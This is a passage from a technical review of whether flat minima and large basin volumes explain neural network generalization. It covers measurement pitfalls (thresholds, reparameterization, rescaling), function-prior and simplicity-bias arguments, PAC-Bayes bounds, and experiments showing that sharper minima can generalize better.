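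In a quadratic basin, the average excess loss per example is MacKay's count of well-determined weights divided by 2n. An excess below 2.3 nats requires a count below about 230,000. For typical posterior samples to be nearly as good as the trained network, with an excess of at most 0.01 nats, the count must be at most 1,000. So either the data leave at least 99.9% of the directions almost undetermined, typical samples are much worse than the trained network, or the loss is far from quadratic where most of the posterior mass lies.

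The Gaussian approximation behind the Occam factor is doubtful even when MacKay's count of effective parameters is 1,000. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022) proves an error bound of order √(p³/n), where p is an effective dimension similar to MacKay's count. At n = 50,000, this bound is useful only if p is well below 37. The proof that the posterior concentrates requires only that p be far below n, which is true for a count of 1,000 but not for a count of a million. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the approximation may still work when they fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

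Distance from the centre also causes trouble for noisy-weight methods like Hinton and van Camp's. With a million weights and noise of standard deviation 0.01, every sample is about 10 from the mean, and the standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.007, so the samples form a thin shell. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compares this shell to a soap bubble and attributes the difficulty of training such networks to it. Samples far apart give very different gradients, which makes each training step noisy.

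### Small errors in the radius

For a network with 10^8 weights, an error of 0.1% in every radius changes the estimated volume by a factor of 1.001^(10^8), or about 10^43,000. Knowing the volume to within a factor of ten would require knowing the radii to about two parts in 10^8, which is finer than the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number.

An error in measuring widths changes the volume far more when all the directions share it. Suppose someone measures the 10^8 half-widths of an ellipsoid, each with an independent random error of 0.1%. Most of these errors cancel, and the estimated log volume has a standard deviation of only 10 nats. If all the measured half-widths are 0.1% too large, the log volume is too large by 100,000 nats. An error common to two basins cancels in the ratio of their volumes, but an error that affects all the directions of only one basin can mislead the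 comparison.

A ratio of volumes therefore means little until one knows how well the two sets of radii match. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio by d gives the average difference in log radius, which one can compare with the likely error. For two networks with 10^8 weights, a volume ratio of 10^43,000 corresponds to an average difference in radius of about 0.1%.

### The threshold

Errors from the choice of loss threshold ε may not cancel when the volumes of two basins are compared. For a single weight w, let basin A have loss w² and basin B have loss 100w⁴. At ε = 0.1, A extends 0.32 from the minimum and B extends 0.18, so A is larger. At ε = 0.001, the distances are 0.032 and 0.056, so B is larger. If each loss is instead summed over 1,000 weights, the ratio of the volumes changes by a factor of 10^500 between the two thresholds. If both losses were purely quadratic, the ratio would stay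 the same.

Trained networks show both kinds of behaviour. Fan and colleagues found the same trends on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, but on the swiss roll, changing the threshold could change which minimum appeared larger. Even where the trend held, its size depended on the threshold. On MNIST, the largest measured radius declined as the number of training examples grew, and the fitted power law had an exponent of −0.18 at a threshold of 0.1 and −0.26 at 0.01.

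Fixing a distance instead avoids the need for a threshold. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) considers all parameter settings at a fixed distance from a trained network and weights each by a factor that falls exponentially with its loss. The logarithm of the total is called the local entropy. The calculation separates the growth of the shell from the part that depends on the loss. Without this separation, in 1,000 dimensions the total would grow by a factor of about 10^41 between radius 0.10 and radius 0.11 even if the loss were the same everywhere. But the result depends on the chosen distance and on how steeply the weighting falls with the loss.

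### The coordinates

Uniform volume also depends on how the weights are parameterized. In a space of 1,000 weights, a box with every weight between 0.9 and 1.1 has the same volume as a box with every weight between 9.9 and 10.1. If the network stores the logarithm of each weight instead, the first box is about ten times wider than the second in every direction and has about 10^1,000 times the volume, although both boxes contain the same networks as before.

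Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, attribute this inconsistency to neglect of the metric G, a matrix that defines the length of a small step at each point. Lengths and volumes both depend on G. Researchers usually take it to be the identity matrix and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates. If they convert it properly, the determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are the same in all coordinates, like the trace that Ahmed and colleagues used.

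The method makes any choice of the metric G consistent but does not identify the right one. The identity matrix for the weights and the identity matrix for their logarithms are both valid metrics, and they rank the two boxes differently. Kristiadi and colleagues also rule out the Fisher matrix, which Ahmed and colleagues use as G, for networks with more weights than the data can determine, because it is singular there. They do not solve the separate problem that different weights in the same coordinates can compute the same function.

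### Rescaled layers

Dinh and colleagues exploited that second problem. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number a and dividing the next by a lowers the curvatures along the first layer's weights by a factor of a² and raises those along the second layer's by a². If the two layers contribute t₁ and t₂ to the trace of the Hessian, the new trace is t₁/a² + t₂a². Changing a can make the trace and the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, but it cannot lower the trace below 2√(t₁t₂).

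Rescaling can also distort measures that use many eigenvalues. Dinh and colleagues prove that it can make at least r − m of the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large, where r is the rank of the Hessian and m is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

Rescaling the two layers multiplies uniform volume by the factor a^(m₁ − m₂) given earlier, so the volume stays the same only if the layers have equally many weights. Without biases, a network with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and 10 outputs has 470,400 weights in its first layer and 6,000 in its second. Rescaling with a = 1.01 multiplies a region's volume by about 10^2,007.

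The low-loss region has infinite volume whether or not the layers have the same number of weights. If the numbers differ, a small box of low-loss weights can be stretched to any volume by rescaling with a suitably large or small a. If they are equal, every rescaled copy of the box has the same volume v. Dinh and colleagues choose a value of a large enough that the copy does not overlap the original, then rescale the copy by a again, and so on. The connected region therefore contains infinitely many separate boxes of volume v.

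A Gaussian measure gives the region a finite size but favors smaller weights. Scherlis and Belrose use the bits-back argument to express the description length of a region as a constant, minus the logarithm of its volume, plus α/2 times the average of |w|² over the region. For a million weights with α = 1 and |w|² near one million, making every weight 1% larger adds about 10,050 nats to the description length, as does making every half-width of the region 1% narrower.

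The table shows that the measures give different results for copies of one network. The layers have 1,000 and 100 weights. At a = 1, their squared norms are 1,000 and 100, and they contribute 90 and 10 to the trace. Each volume is that of a small region around the weights, relative to its volume at a = 1. The Gaussian has α = 1.

| a | Trace of the Hessian | Uniform volume | Gaussian probability |
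|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 362.5 | 10^(−271) | 10^(−173) |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 10^271 | 10^(−364) |
| 10 | 1,000.9 | 10^900 | 10^(−20,576) |

The copy at a = 2 has the lowest trace, the one at a = 10 has the largest uniform volume, and the one at a = 1 has the highest Gaussian probability. The Gaussian density is higher at a = 1/2 than at a = 1 because the weights are smaller, but the volume is also smaller, and this outweighs the gain in density. Gaussian probability is therefore highest for copies whose layers have roughly the norms that random initialization gives them.

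Extreme rescalings may be rare in practice. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, rescaled trained networks and found that flatness quickly returned to a typical value when training continued. They also point out that a popular remedy, multiplying the eigenvalues of each layer's Hessian by the squared norm of that layer's weights, corrects for rescaling a whole layer but not always for rescaling a single hidden unit.

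Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proposes a more thorough remedy, which merges all the weight settings that a symmetry connects into one point. In the two-weight network, all pairs with the same product p = w₁w₂ become a single point. The loss is ½(p − 1)², and at ε = 0.005 the basin is the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 instead of a strip with infinite area. For squared loss and networks that fit the training data exactly, Miyagawa defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian in the merged space and proves that a small trace limits how strongly the outputs respond, on average, to small changes in the training inputs. If the training examples also cover the data well enough, this gives a bound on the test error.

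Merging removes the rescaling problem, but one must still choose a metric. With a target of 3 instead of 1, for example, the curvature at the minimum is 1 if one measures distance in p and 9 if one measures it in ln p. Miyagawa's theorems hold for any fixed metric, with constants that depend on it. The main numerical test, with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, confirmed a proven limit on flatness in terms of batch size and learning rate. It did not test whether the new measure predicts test error.

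### How many basins?

Volume arguments often depend on the number of basins as well as their sizes, for instance when many small basins have more total volume than a few large ones. That number depends on the loss threshold ε used to define a basin. If the loss on the lowest path between two minima rises 0.03 above its value at the minima, they lie in separate basins at ε = 0.01 and in the same basin at ε = 0.05.

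Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and searched for low-loss paths between them. The loss was often lower along the paths than at their ends, so the separately trained networks share a basin as defined here. However, *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) reports that some pairs of networks had a high barrier between them even on the best path found, depending on their width and the batch size used in training.

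Di Carlo and colleagues also found that the curvature rises sharply along the paths, away from the ends. When they placed a network on a path and trained it with SGD steps confined to the path, it drifted back to the nearer end, even where that meant a higher loss. This can be explained by a simple model in which a noisy particle in a valley spends time at each place in proportion to the valley's width there. The width is proportional to 1/√g, where g is the curvature. (The paper's derivation drops a factor of ½ and gives 1/g.) If the curvature doubles in 1,000 directions halfway along a path, the particle is about 10^150 times less likely to be there than at the ends. Two minima can therefore belong to one connected basin and still be effectively separate for any process that moves at random.

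The same ambiguity affects the 100! copies of a minimum that come from reordering 100 hidden units. The copies form one basin if low-loss paths connect them all, and up to about 10^158 separate basins if not.

### When differences exceed the errors

Fan and colleagues reply that the volumes differ by more than the errors, which is reasonable for some of these problems. Huang and colleagues estimated a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between the volumes of good and poisoned minima, and a disputed factor of 10^158 cannot reverse a gap that large. A measurement error of 0.1% in the radii would not remove it either, since the gap corresponds to a difference of about 9% in every radius.

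Rescaling is a more serious problem. In the network with 784 inputs described above, a 5% rescaling of the layers changes the uniform volume by about 9,800 orders of magnitude. Fan and colleagues correct for this by measuring each weight's displacement in units of the norm of its layer or convolutional filter. Rescaling a layer then changes the unit and the displacement by the same factor, so the measured distances stay the same. The drawback is that every minimum has its own unit of volume. On MNIST, they repeated the measurements without this correction and found the same qualitative trends, with more variation between runs, but the exponent of the power law halved, from −0.18 to −0.09.

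The reply is weaker for the swiss roll and modular arithmetic, where the volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between the groups of minima that Fan and colleagues wanted to compare. Their checks also cannot rule out the radial estimator's bias.

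## The volume of a region and the volume of a function

A basin covers only one of the places in weight space where a function f occurs. The function prior P(f), the chance that randomly drawn weights compute f, adds up all of them:

P(f) = ∫ p(w) dw, taken over all weights w that compute f.

Two settings of a classifier's weights compute the same function if they give every input the same label, so defining P(f) requires no loss threshold. Experimenters usually consider a finite set of inputs, such as the training and test images together. The function is then the list of labels the network gives those inputs.

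### Counting the copies

In a network with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, a solution in which all the neurons differ has 1,000! reordered copies, about 10^2568. A solution that uses only ten of the neurons, with the outgoing weights of the other 990 set to zero, has about 10^30 copies, because reordering the unused neurons only moves the weights within the same region.

If the region around the second solution is 10^2000 times larger than the region around the first, comparing only these two regions favours the second. But the total volume around all copies of the first solution is larger than the total around all copies of the second, by about 538 orders of magnitude. The number of copies cancels out of the comparison only when both solutions use the same number of neurons.

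### Why probable functions should be simple

To explain why simple functions should fill more of weight space, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, turn to algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its outputs. The core of the argument is a coding scheme:

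1. The rule that turns weights into a function is short. It describes the architecture, and adding more weights hardly lengthens it.
2. A program that contains this rule can go through every possible setting of the weights, stored at finite precision, and work out the probability of every function.
3. With these probabilities, the program can assign f a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits.
4. The rule and the code word together describe f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant.

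It follows that P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant). No program can compute K exactly, so researchers replace it with an approximation and adjust the constants.

The bound excludes functions that are both complicated and probable, but it does not make every simple function probable. According to *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), random deep networks are unlikely to produce some simple functions. The bound also holds for a map that gives every function the same probability, so it can't show that networks have a bias. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a bias in one special case, the perceptron, which has no hidden layer and favours functions that give nearly all inputs the same label.

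For larger networks the evidence comes from sampling. Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 0.011/r, and all the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs compress well. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect.

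They estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. But ten billion draws can only reveal functions with a probability above about 10^−10, so roughly 30 of those orders of magnitude are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

### Simple functions are few

A random draw may be complicated even if every complicated function is improbable, because there are so many complicated functions. *A brief note on simplicity bias* illustrates this with strings of zeros and ones, very few of which are almost entirely one symbol. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−cK), the total probability of all functions of complexity K is proportional to 2^((1 − c)K). With c = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. With c = 0.9, a function of complexity 0 is about 10^35 times as probable as any single function of complexity 128, yet a random draw is about 7,000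 times as likely to have complexity 128 as complexity 0.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the strength of the bias matters by weakening it. They used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons, in which larger random weights make the functions more erratic. When the standard deviation of the weights was 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. When it was 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but most randomly drawn functions were complicated.

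They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data does no better than chance. The networks with the stronger bias had much lower test error when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complicated. Fully connected networks trained on small sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images also did worse as the initial weights grew, and the gap narrowed when the researchers corrupted some of the labels.

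Larger initial weights also change the starting point of training, which might explain the higher error even if the prior plays no role. To address this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that its most accurate functions fit the training set. This calculation, which involves no training, closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. They could not repeat it for images because the networks are too large. They also could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so the experiment shows only that a weaker bias increases error.

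### How many guesses, and how many examples

The function prior also determines how many examples are enough for guess and check. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) and *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyse this procedure. Let p be the probability that one draw of the weights computes the target function, which gives every input its correct label.

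1. The target function always fits the training data, so guess and check needs at most 1/p draws on average.
2. The draws do not depend on the training data, so the first 1/p of them form a fixed list of candidates.
3. A candidate whose true error exceeds e fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−e·n).
4. The expected number of bad candidates on the list that fit the data is therefore at most exp(−e·n)/p. This is small once n is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/e.

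The number of draws is random, so the exact statement needs slightly more data. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the error is below e with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / e.

With p = 2^−1,000, e = 5% and δ = 1%, about 14,200 examples are enough. The number of weights affects the formula only through p. The procedure would need about 10^301 draws, so nobody could run it.

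The bound can also be understood in terms of volume. After n examples, the functions with error above e that still fit the data hold, on average, at most exp(−e·n) of the prior probability. This limit shrinks with each example, while the target function keeps its full prior probability p.

The bound is useful only if p is not too small. To estimate p, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrower network, called the teacher, produces every label correctly, and that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. For example, the trained network might have 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, and the teacher ten hidden neurons.

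The larger network copies the teacher if ten of its neurons have the teacher's 7,840 incoming weights, their ten outgoing weights match the teacher's, and the other 990 outgoing weights are zero. These conditions fix 8,840 weights, and the remaining 776,160 can take any value. With Q = 4, ln(1/p) is at most 12,255 nats, and about 123,000 examples guarantee an error below 10%. A bound that counted all 785,000 weights would need 10.9 million examples for the same guarantee.

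The ten working neurons can occupy any positions in the layer, and these reordered copies multiply p by about 10^30, which lowers −log p by 69 nats. For a function that needs specific values for all 785,000 weights, reordering multiplies p by 10^2568, but fixing the additional weights reduces p by about 467,000 orders of magnitude. In this network, the simple function has more volume because of its free weights, and the number of copies hardly matters.

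The bound depends mostly on the assumption that a narrow, error-free teacher exists. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the network's 30% test error if there were a teacher with about 241,000 weights. Nobody has found one, and the theorem covers only two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. If the teacher makes some errors, the required number of examples grows as 1/e² instead of 1/e. For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues replace the fixed set of values with the assumption that no input lies too close to the teacher's decision boundaries. On random Gaussian inputs, this gave no better bound.

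### PAC-Bayes bounds for functions

The PAC-Bayes theorem used earlier for noisy weights also applies to distributions over functions. If Q is the distribution that guess and check samples from, its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set. The target is one of these functions, so the divergence is at most ln(1/p). (Buzaglo and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round.)

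Valle-Pérez and colleagues computed the resulting bound for three image datasets, each divided into two classes, with 10,000 training examples. They estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions. Networks with randomly drawn weights approach this distribution as their layers become infinitely wide.

| Images | Convolutional network: test error | Bound | Fully connected network: test error | Bound |
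|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the three data sets correctly, and they rise as the researchers randomize more labels. For CIFAR-10 they guarantee little or nothing, since guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%. The bounds apply to networks trained by gradient descent only if training finds each function with probability roughly proportional to P(f).

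Bounds over weights include a cost that has no effect on predictions. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, group all weight settings with the same predictions into one class and prove that

KL over weights = KL over classes + average KL within each class.

If the prior treats all orderings of 1,000 hidden neurons alike and Q is concentrated around one of them, the second term includes ln(1,000!) = 5,912 nats. That is more than the entire KL divergence of 5,144 nats that Dziugaite and Roy reported for their network with one layer of 600 neurons. Spreading Q evenly over all the orderings removes this contribution without changing any prediction. Honavar and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of predictions, the divergence is smallest when Q is spread within each class in proportion to the prior, and that this minimum equals the first term.

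*PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) applies the theorem directly to classes of weights related by a symmetry. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses representations of the weights that do not change when the layers are rescaled. It also explains that researchers usually work with weights because the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions over weights has a simple formula, whereas the divergence between the resulting distributions over functions is hard to compute. The saving may also be smaller than in the example, because Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on the starting weights, so it did not treat all orderings alike.

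The width of one basin therefore gives only an upper limit on a function's description length. A function can have a short description because its basin is wide, because it has many basins, or both.

### Flatness and P(f) under a change of optimizer

Zhang and colleagues compared flatness with P(f) as predictors of test error. They trained networks on 500 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with two classes, and added mislabelled images to vary the quality of the solutions, as in the poisoning experiments. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the trained weights, and estimated P(f) with a Gaussian process.

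With plain SGD, flatness and log P(f) both correlated with test accuracy, though the correlation was much weaker for flatness. For the fully connected network, switching to Adam or entropy-SGD could break the correlation for flatness but hardly changed the one for log P(f). The two optimizers gave about the same test accuracy as SGD, so the differences in flatness did not reflect differences in generalization. The correlation for flatness deteriorated less in a 50-layer residual network trained with Adam.

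Zhang and colleagues also followed one network during training. It fitted all its training labels after 140 passes through the data, and its sharpness kept falling for hundreds more passes, although its predictions and P(f) stayed the same. Rescaling the layers by a factor of 5.9 then made the sharpness jump but left P(f) unchanged.

These results are strong evidence against local flatness as a general explanation, but the comparison gives P(f) two advantages. Its Gaussian process estimate depends only on the labels the network gives to the training and test images, so rescaling the weights cannot affect it. The estimate also uses the network's predictions on the test images, whereas sharpness uses only the training data.

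Suppose the Gaussian process, after seeing the training labels, gives each correct test label a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Each wrong prediction lowers ln P(f) by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, so ln P(f) would be 439 nats lower for a network with 300 errors on 1,000 test images than for one with 100 errors. P(f) would therefore correlate very closely with test error, but mainly because the Gaussian process predicts the test labels well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation still lacks a proper theoretical explanation.

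### Is the argument circular?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that volume as a basic explanation of generalization is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a solution generalizes depends on the correct labels of inputs outside the training set, but simplicity bias is a property of the function prior, which exists before anyone chooses a target.

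The network with 128 possible inputs shows that they are right about the definition. Suppose 64 randomly chosen training inputs all have the label 0. Under one target function, the other 64 inputs also have the label 0, and under another they all have the label 1. The constant function 0, which is among the most probable functions for this network, makes no errors on the unseen inputs under the first target and gets every one wrong under the second. The training set and all the volumes are the same in both cases, so the claim that generalizing solutions have large volume can be true for one target and false for the other.

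For guess and check, it is also close to a tautology to say that the test error is low because most of the volume belongs to accurate functions. The expected test error is the average error of all the functions that fit the training data, weighted by their volume. For gradient descent the claim could be false, because training might not choose functions in proportion to their volume. The objection also doesn't apply to the volume of a single basin of low training loss, which one can measure without test labels.

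Explaining generalization by simplicity bias can also be circular. The explanation works only if real targets are simple, and if our only evidence for this is that neural networks learn them well, we are assuming what we want to explain. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises this problem. "Simple" must also be defined independently of P(f), or the bias is true by definition. Lempel–Ziv complexity meets this requirement because it can be calculated from the outputs alone. But Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that different complexity measures capture different regularities, and they leave open which of them best describes real data.

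Mingard and colleagues avoid the circularity by choosing targets of known complexity and changing only the network. For photographs, a narrow teacher would be independent evidence that the labels are simple. Buzaglo and colleagues warn that ordinary training may be unable to find such a network even if one exists.

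## Sharper minima that generalize better

The second premise of the volume argument is that larger regions hold functions that generalize better. The poisoned networks described earlier were not a clean test of this, because having to fit extra examples may have shrunk their basins. Fan and colleagues separated this effect from that of poor generalization by adding correctly labeled examples, which improve generalization.

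### Solutions from more data, measured on less

The experiment covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, the swiss roll and modular arithmetic with modulus 97:

1. Train networks on growing fractions of a data set, for example from 60 MNIST images up to all 60,000.
2. Compute the loss of every network on one small training set alone. The larger sets contain the small one, so all the networks fit it and are minima of the same loss surface.
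3. Measure each network's basin on that surface with the radial estimator, using 500 random directions. The basin includes weights with a loss below 0.1, or below 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much smaller.
4. Average over 10 seeds, which change both the starting weights and the choice of examples.

On the small set's loss surface, the network trained only on that set had the largest basin. Networks trained on more data had smaller basins but much better test accuracy. On MNIST, the network trained on 60 images reached 67.5% test accuracy, against 97.7% for the one trained on all the images. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on 50 images reached 19.7%, against 52.8% for the one trained on the full set.

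The radial estimator is biased, but this result barely depends on it. On the 60-image MNIST surface, the network trained on more data also had shorter mean and minimum distances to the basin's edge at every loss threshold tried. The networks that generalize better are therefore sharper in the ordinary sense, whatever their exact volumes.

The measurements also show that the poisoning experiments mixed two effects. Fitting more examples shrinks a basin even when the labels are correct and generalization improves, so bad generalization is only part of the reason poisoned networks have small basins. But wrong labels shrank the basins more than the same number of correct labels did, so they have an effect of their own.

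A likely reason for the shrinkage is that a network trained on 60 images can put its decision boundaries far from all of them, while 60,000 images force the boundaries to pass between close neighbours. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis tested a version of this idea on artificial two-class problems in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025). As they moved the classes closer together, the trained networks became sharper but still generalized perfectly.

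On the image tasks, the size of the basin that training finds follows a power law, r ∝ D^α, over three orders of magnitude, where r is the largest measured distance to the basin's edge and D is the number of training examples. Each network is measured on its own training set.

| Data and network | α | Test accuracy, all data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
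| MNIST, fully connected, trained with SAM | −0.15 | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained with SGD | −0.14 | 97.9% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 88.2% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 75.5% | 23.0% |

For the first network in the table, which has about 235,000 weights, a thousandfold increase in data cuts the radius to 28%, so the volume falls by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. Within each data set, the networks that generalize better have basins that shrink more slowly. Fan and colleagues suggest that these networks' training loss is already closer to the loss on the full distribution, so new examples change it less. The exponent means little, since it depends on the loss threshold, the units of distance and the length of training.

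### Swiss roll, modular arithmetic and grokking

On the swiss roll and modular arithmetic, the pattern no longer holds once the training set is large enough. Networks trained on still more data sometimes have larger basins than the network that training finds, and no power law appears. This fits the idea that flatter solutions generalize better, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that training finds the largest basins. Fan and colleagues suggest that the smaller basins may be more numerous, but they did not count them. The variation between seeds is as large as the differences in basin size. Fan and colleagues also found a contrived case in which a basin grows as data are added. They trained on MNIST images with unequal numbers per class and measured the basin on a smaller, balanced set.

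Fan and colleagues also used modular arithmetic to study grokking. They trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of the possible problems and extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly. The basin volume fell steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. The researchers suggest that the final network implements a simple algorithm, although its minimum is not flat.

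Other measures moved the opposite way during grokking. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated learning coefficient and the Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and tracked relative flatness, a measure proposed by Petzka and colleagues. For the last layer's weight matrix with rows w_s, it is

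κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr(H_st), summed over all pairs of rows s and t,

where H_st is the block of second derivatives for rows s and t, and a small κ means a flat solution. Rescaling does not change it. In the two-weight network, κ is w₂² · w₁² = 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). It stayed high while the transformer memorized and dropped sharply when generalization began.

These results can both hold, because κ describes only one layer, while the basin volume depends on all of them. Higher confidence may also explain part of the drop in κ. With two classes, the curvature of the log loss with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers this curvature about a hundredfold without changing any predicted class.

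Han and colleagues have stronger evidence from intervention. When they added a penalty that pushed training away from flat solutions, generalization came later, even in residual networks on CIFAR-10, where grokking does not normally occur. This suggests that something the penalty disturbs matters for generalization, though besides flatness, the penalty may have disturbed the features that the last layer receives.

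### Comparing solutions from the same data

Training on 60,000 images selects a network using information that the loss surface for 60 images does not contain. The network's sharpness on that surface shows that some sharp minima generalize well, but it does not show that a sharp minimum is a good choice for someone with only the 60 images.

Suppose the minima that fit a small data set form one flat region, with a weight of one million, and a billion sharp regions, each with a weight of one. If the probability that a region contains the correct solution is proportional to its weight, the correct solution has a 99.9% chance of being in a sharp region. But the flat region is still a million times more likely to contain it than any particular sharp region. The best single choice can therefore be flat even though the correct solution is almost certainly sharp.

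This is why the experiment contradicts the claim that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones, but not the claim that training finds large volumes. On the image tasks, training found the largest basin measured at every data size. When examples are added, the old large basin rises above the loss threshold, and training finds a solution whose basin was relatively small before. This is consistent with a preference for volume but doesn't establish one. Networks trained on more data had to satisfy extra constraints, so their basins would tend to be smaller on the small dataset even without such a preference.

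When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed, flatter solutions usually did better. SAM and small batches both produced larger basins and higher test accuracy. The gains were small on MNIST, where SAM added 0.1 percentage points with all the data and 0.3 points with 60 images, while more data added 30 points. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the relation between volume and accuracy was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data.

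Mason-Williams and colleagues found that larger image networks trained with weight decay, altered copies of the images, or SAM were often sharper than those trained without them, even by measures that rescaling does not affect, and still generalized better. Among the unregularized networks, flatter ones tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, but this was not true among networks trained with both SAM and altered images.

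Differences in confidence may again explain some of this. One of the measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, is computed from the product of the weights and the loss gradient, and that gradient approaches zero as a network fits its training examples with near certainty. Regularization usually keeps a network from becoming that certain, which alone can make it score as sharper. Training on altered images also resembles training on more data, and more data made networks sharper in the other experiments.

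### A flat minimizer that fails on new data

The experiments leave open whether a strict enough definition of flatness could guarantee good generalization. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that it cannot in stochastic convex optimization, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights and the goal is a low average loss on new examples. They call a minimum ρ-flat if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance ρ of it, which is a much stricter condition than small curvature.

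In their construction, an example z is a random string of 2^n zeros and ones, and there are d = 2^n + 1 weights, restricted to a ball of radius 1. The loss is

f(w, z) = ½ · max( √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + w_d²) − ρ, 0 )², with ρ at most ½.

An example with zᵢ = 0 ignores the weight wᵢ. The proof compares two minimizers of the training loss:

1. Each position i is zero in all n training examples with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n positions, so with probability above 63% at least one of them, say I, is zero in every example.
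2. Set w_I = 1 and all other weights to zero. No training example depends on w_I, so the training loss is zero and stays zero within distance ρ.
3. A new example has z_I = 1 half the time, and its loss is then ½(1 − ρ)². The average loss on new data is at least 1/16, however large n is.
4. Now set w_d = ρ and all other weights to zero. The loss is zero on every possible example, but it rises by ½δ² when w_d increases by δ, so this minimizer is sharp.

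The flat minimizer fails because the data do not constrain w_I, so the loss is flat in w_I at every value, including bad ones. Real networks have a mild form of this problem in the weights attached to pixels that are always blank.

The theorem does not show that flat regions are generally worse. Setting all the weights to zero gives another ρ-flat minimizer with no loss on new data, and the sharp minimizer lies on the edge of the flat ball around zero. Because the loss is convex, all these points belong to one basin, so the example does not show whether larger basins are better than smaller ones. A Gaussian prior centred on zero would also give w_I = 1 a lower density than w_I = 0.

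Schliserman and colleagues extend the result to a version of SAM that takes each gradient at the worst point within radius r. In their example, training starts at a ρ-flat solution that is perfect on new data. If r is slightly larger than ρ, the worst point has a positive loss and the method takes a small step away from the solution. Several points tie for worst, and the proof relies on always choosing one that leads to a step in a new direction that doesn't affect the training loss. Ten thousand perpendicular steps of length 0.01 move the solution a distance of 1, where the loss on new data is large. The method still converges to a flat minimum. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD are known to generalize well in this setting.

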